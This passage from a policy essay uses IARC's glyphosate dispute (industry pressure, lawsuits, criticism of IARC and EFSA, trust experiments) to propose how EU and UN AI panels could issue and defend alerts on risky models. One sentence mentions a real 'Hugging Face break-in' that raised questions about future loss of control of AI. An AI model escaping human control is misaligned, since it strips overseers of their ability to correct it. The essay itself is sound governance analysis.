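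### Pressure from Congress

The Intercept's *Emails Show Monsanto Orchestrated GOP Effort to Intimidate Cancer Researchers* (2019) describes how consultants for Monsanto drafted a letter in 2016 for Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman, to send to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), IARC's largest funder. The draft accused IARC of "bunk science" and threatened to reassess NIH's budget. Aderholt's actual letter asked for a briefing and repeated many of the draft's demands in different words. Bayer, which had since bought Monsanto, told The Intercept that the company had only wanted a fair, science-based discussion.

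In September 2016, the chairman of the House oversight committee asked NIH why it funded IARC, an agency with "a record of controversy, retractions, and inconsistencies", according to Chemistry World. In December 2017, the House science committee warned that it might reconsider American funding unless IARC became more open. Williams reported in *House committee defoliates NIH funding for WHO program* that House appropriators then withheld the American contribution to IARC, about $2 million a year, because of the glyphosate verdict. That was roughly 5% of the agency's budget.

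Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer* (2026), from the website in Monsanto's plan, reported in March that the United States was ending its support for IARC. In June, the American health department's *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans* accused IARC of blurring hazard and risk and of "equating red meat to tobacco products". IARC puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco, but red meat one group lower, with glyphosate.

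Monsanto's campaign can't explain all of this, since the United States had also left the World Health Organization. IARC's *Director's Report* (2026) describes growing financial pressure, but also reports that Portugal joined as the agency's 30th participating state. An agency with many funders can more easily survive losing one. The UN panel, whose named donors are three governments and one private fund, would be more exposed to such a loss.

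Individual scientists came under pressure too. IARC's *Confidential briefing for Governing Council Members* (2016) reports that Monsanto's lawyers sent wide-ranging subpoenas to American members of the working group and their employers. The lawyers also wrote to members in other countries, according to Le Monde. IARC (2017) reminded all parties not to intimidate its experts. Before members join, an AI panel should tell them who will answer such demands and who will pay for a lawyer. Otherwise, those at small universities may have the most reason to avoid a controversial alert.

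### The verdict in court

The law firm Dechert says IARC's classification triggered a wave of lawsuits. More than 100,000 people have sued Monsanto, according to National Law Review. In the first trial, in 2018, a jury awarded a groundskeeper $289 million, which a judge cut to $78 million.

IARC had judged whether glyphosate can cause cancer. Its classification could help a plaintiff argue that point in court, but it couldn't settle whether glyphosate had caused that person's cancer or whether Monsanto should have warned them, which the jury also had to decide.

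On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in a case brought by John Durnell, whom a Missouri jury had awarded $1.25 million. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal law stops states from adding to a label the EPA has approved, and the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. The Court did not rule on whether glyphosate is safe. The ruling cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement, according to Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

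Someone harmed by an AI product might also cite an alert as evidence in court under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. This gives providers another reason to contest alerts. Every alert should therefore state that it makes no finding about who or what caused a particular injury.

### Complaints that deserved an answer

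Some of IARC's critics made better arguments than the campaign around them did. Tarone (2018), in *On the International Agency for Research on Cancer classification of glyphosate*, accepted IARC's criteria and its choice of studies but argued that the verdict rested on an incomplete summary of the experiments. A panel can't dismiss that argument by pointing to Monsanto's emails.

In October 2017 Reuters compared a draft of the glyphosate monograph with the published version and reported that IARC had removed findings favourable to glyphosate. IARC (2018) replied that most of the changes concerned the Greim review, which gave too little information for the working group to check. It added that members often change drafts during a meeting and that its own staff don't write the text.

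The explanation is plausible, but outsiders couldn't verify it because IARC keeps its drafts confidential. In 2016 the agency also advised its experts not to release documents after some received legal requests, according to Scientific American's *WHO Cancer Agency Asked Experts to Withhold Weed-Killer Documents*. IARC says that confidentiality protects scientists from interference and that the US National Research Council follows the same practice. The legal requests, which included subpoenas, show that interference was a real risk. A panel could keep its drafts private and still publish a list of the main changes, with a reason for each, without naming anyone.

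Critics also joked that IARC thinks everything causes cancer, since it had placed only one agent in Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic". IARC replied that it reviews only agents already suspected of causing cancer. It also argued that its first classifications are cautious, because most reclassifications move an agent to a higher group. The reclassifications are weaker evidence than they seem, because scientists may be more likely to keep studying agents that already look dangerous.

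IARC revised its Preamble in January 2019, after an advisory group met in November 2018. The new rules set out more systematic methods for finding and judging studies, and organised the evidence on mechanisms around ten "key characteristics" of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA. They also abolished Group 4, the only category for agents judged probably not to cause cancer in humans.

The revision made IARC's reasoning easier to follow, but working groups still judge only hazard, use only public evidence and deliberate over confidential drafts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, complained that the process had "not substantially changed", which was fair on the points that mattered most to industry. Better methods won't satisfy critics who object to judging hazard alone. After IARC classified another weedkiller, atrazine, as probably carcinogenic,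 the EPA accused it of stirring up fear by grouping different hazards together, according to Health Policy Watch's *US EPA Dismisses WHO Cancer Agency Determination*.

### EFSA and a million signatures

EFSA reached the opposite conclusion on glyphosate, and its critics accused it of siding with industry. In January 2016 its director, Bernhard Url, replied to 96 scientists who had criticised the assessment. FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016) reports that he described IARC's classification as a screening exercise and only one part of a risk assessment. Later that year EFSA agreed to share raw data from company studies with members of the European Parliament who had requested it.

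In 2017, newspapers reported that Germany's draft assessment contained long passages copied from the companies' application. A study commissioned by members of the Parliament later classed about half the text in the chapters on published health studies as plagiarism. The German institute BfR replied that assessors routinely reproduce a company's summary when they agree with it. Even if that was normal practice, readers couldn't easily tell which sentences came from the regulator and which from Monsanto and its partners.

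The petition against glyphosate was a European citizens' initiative, a procedure that obliges the Commission to respond once a million people have signed. Organisers submitted 1,070,865 signatures in October 2017. They wanted a ban, publicly commissioned studies and binding targets for reducing pesticide use. In December the Commission refused the ban and the new targets but promised a law on openness, which became the 2019 regulation on company studies.

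Germany had reviewed glyphosate alone, but four countries shared the work for the next review. Campaigners still went to court over the 2023 renewal, since more openness couldn't satisfy people who wanted glyphosate banned.

Critics of both IARC and EFSA concentrated on what the panel had kept private. IARC used public evidence but didn't release its drafts, and industry attacked the secrecy of its deliberations. Campaigners attacked EFSA for relying on company studies that it couldn't publish. A panel should therefore expect opposition under any rules and choose ones that let it answer with documents.

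### What experiments show about openness

Openness about uncertainty can reduce trust. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, some with a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal caveat reduced it more. This supports giving a probability with its range in an alert.

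Admitting bad news can also have mixed effects. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. People who read a frank account of its drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it reduced trust.

Publishing a 34–26 vote may reduce public confidence in an alert. In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice compared experiments on several kinds of uncertainty. Telling people about margins of error usually did no harm and sometimes helped, but telling them that experts disagreed tended to have negative effects. The case for publishing the count is still stronger, but this risk is a reason to explain exactly what the dissenters doubt.

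Disclosing interests can also lower trust in good work. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high for company-funded trials as for NIH-funded ones, and doctors rated even rigorous trials lower when a company had funded them. Disclosure gave the doctors a reason for caution, but they relied on it too heavily. An AI panel that publishes its members' ties should state alongside each one how it dealt with it.

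The philosopher Stephen John (2018) argues more broadly against openness. He says many people have an unrealistic picture of how scientists work, so an honest record of compromises and disputes can make sound research look corrupt. His example is the emails stolen from climate researchers in 2009. This is a good reason to publish explanations instead of raw minutes, but it doesn't justify hiding the evidence, because a panel that withholds whatever people might misread also hides its mistakes.

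Most of these experiments measured attitudes just after people read a short text, and none involved a company with billions of dollars at stake. They are more useful for choosing the wording of an alert than for predicting how a panel would fare in a ten-year dispute.

### Nationality and appointment by states

The EU panel has only one more European member than its nationality quota requires, so it has room for just one more outsider. Yet most of the leading providers are American or Chinese. A provider could present an alert as Europeans judging a foreign competitor, much as the American health department now objects to foreign assessments of cancer hazards.

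The quota is defensible because the panel advises on EU law and the risks it considers must affect the EU. It is also based on nationality, so a German who works in California counts as European. The Commission could soften the objection by making sure one of the 11 members from elsewhere is among the three people who draft an alert. It shouldn't require that member to come from the provider's country, because that would suggest that experts represent their countries.

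The UN panel has broader membership but closer ties to states, because the General Assembly appoints it. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to guide its administration and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a council of 40 states that would approve the annual report. Any state could have added a dissenting footnote, and a two-thirds majority (27 states) could have changed the text.

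The UN was right not to require government approval of its AI panel's reports. Supporters of approval argued that governments are more likely to use a report they have helped to approve. Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel, the IPCC, line by line, but its assessments take six or seven years. A delay like that would be harmful for a warning about one company's model, and approval would also give the provider's home government a chance to weaken the text. Letting a government object in a footnote would do less harm than letting it amend the text, because readers could see which government had objected.

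Tucker and colleagues also object that the UN panel's secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote. According to Oweke, governments had wanted to draw the secretariat from several UN bodies to avoid this. The panel could partly answer the objection by publishing what the secretariat may change in a draft.

### Extreme risks and present harms

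Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel's first report, by emphasizing catastrophic risk, gave much less attention to inequality and other widespread harms from existing systems. They want the panel to explain how it selects and ranks its subjects, though they don't question its members' integrity.

One reply is that attention to extreme risks need not distract from present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. These results on public opinion are little evidence about panels, whose members have limited hours and must leave some subjects out.

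The EU panel could better reply that the law directs it to large-scale risks from the most capable models, while other authorities handle discrimination by a particular employer or bank. But the panel's remit also includes harm to fundamental rights, so a widely used model that systematically misled one group of people could qualify. The line between present and extreme risks is also less clear than the dispute suggests, since the Hugging Face break-in actually happened and also raised questions about future loss of control.

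The request for a published method is reasonable regardless of which risks matter most. Once a year, each panel could publish the subjects it considered, the ones it chose, and its reasons. Readers could then easily spot a subject that the panel kept postponing.

### A protocol for a contested alert

A panel should agree on how it will respond if an alert is contested before it sends its first alert, because members will have little time to decide during a dispute. The table lists six steps, with suggested deadlines and the evidence for each.

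| Step | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the question the panel answered and what it did not assess | First lines of the alert and its public summary | Aspartame and glyphosate show the confusion that follows otherwise, but these are cases, not experiments |
| Publish a reasoning file with the evidence, its grades, the main doubts and the vote | With the public summary | IARC's full glyphosate monograph came four months after its short summary, and EFSA couldn't show its evidence. The experiments support numerical ranges but warn that disagreement costs trust |
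| Let the provider correct facts | Five working days, normally before the vote | The US Government Accountability Office sends agencies its draft reports and publishes their comments. This is established practice, not proof of greater trust |
| Name one spokesperson and a deputy | Before the vote | Weak: IARC's and EFSA's experience suggests that somebody must be ready to answer |
| Correct errors on a public page | Answer serious challenges within ten working days | The IPCC adopted a procedure for errors after a damaging mistake |
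| Ask outsiders to review the alert | One year later | The IPCC's outside review led to reforms, though nobody can isolate its effect on trust |

The provider shouldn't see the facts before the vote if advance notice would help it hide evidence. In that case, the five days should start after the AI Office has secured the documents but before the panel publishes its summary. The panel should mark each correction as accepted or rejected and give a reason, so the provider can't later claim that its corrections were ignored.

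The spokesperson should be a chair or vice-chair who did not draft the alert and has no tie to the provider. The rapporteur knows the evidence better but would be defending their own work. IARC told its governing bodies that it lacked the capacity for a large media campaign and answered only selected attacks. An AI panel will also lack that capacity, so it should prepare a one-page statement in case an alert leaks. Until the summary is published, the statement can explain what an alert means without confirming which model it concerns.

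An AI panel could partly follow IARC, which posts its replies to critics on a public page, but it should also list its own errors. In January 2010, the IPCC had to withdraw a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC adopted a protocol for handling alleged errors in 2011 and later a conflict-of-interest policy. An AI panel's page should show the original wording, the correction and whether the change affects the conclusion. If it does, members should vote again.

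The outside reviewers should have no role in the panel, the AI Office or any provider. A 2014 review gave IARC's programme top marks, but the reviewers included members of IARC's own Scientific Council, which made the result easier to dismiss. Reviewers of an AI alert should see the confidential file and answer two separate questions: whether the panel had good reason to send the alert on the evidence it had, and whether the model turned out to be dangerous. If the threshold for alerts is low, many justified alerts will concern models that turn out not to be dangerous, and the panel should publish both answers even in those cases.
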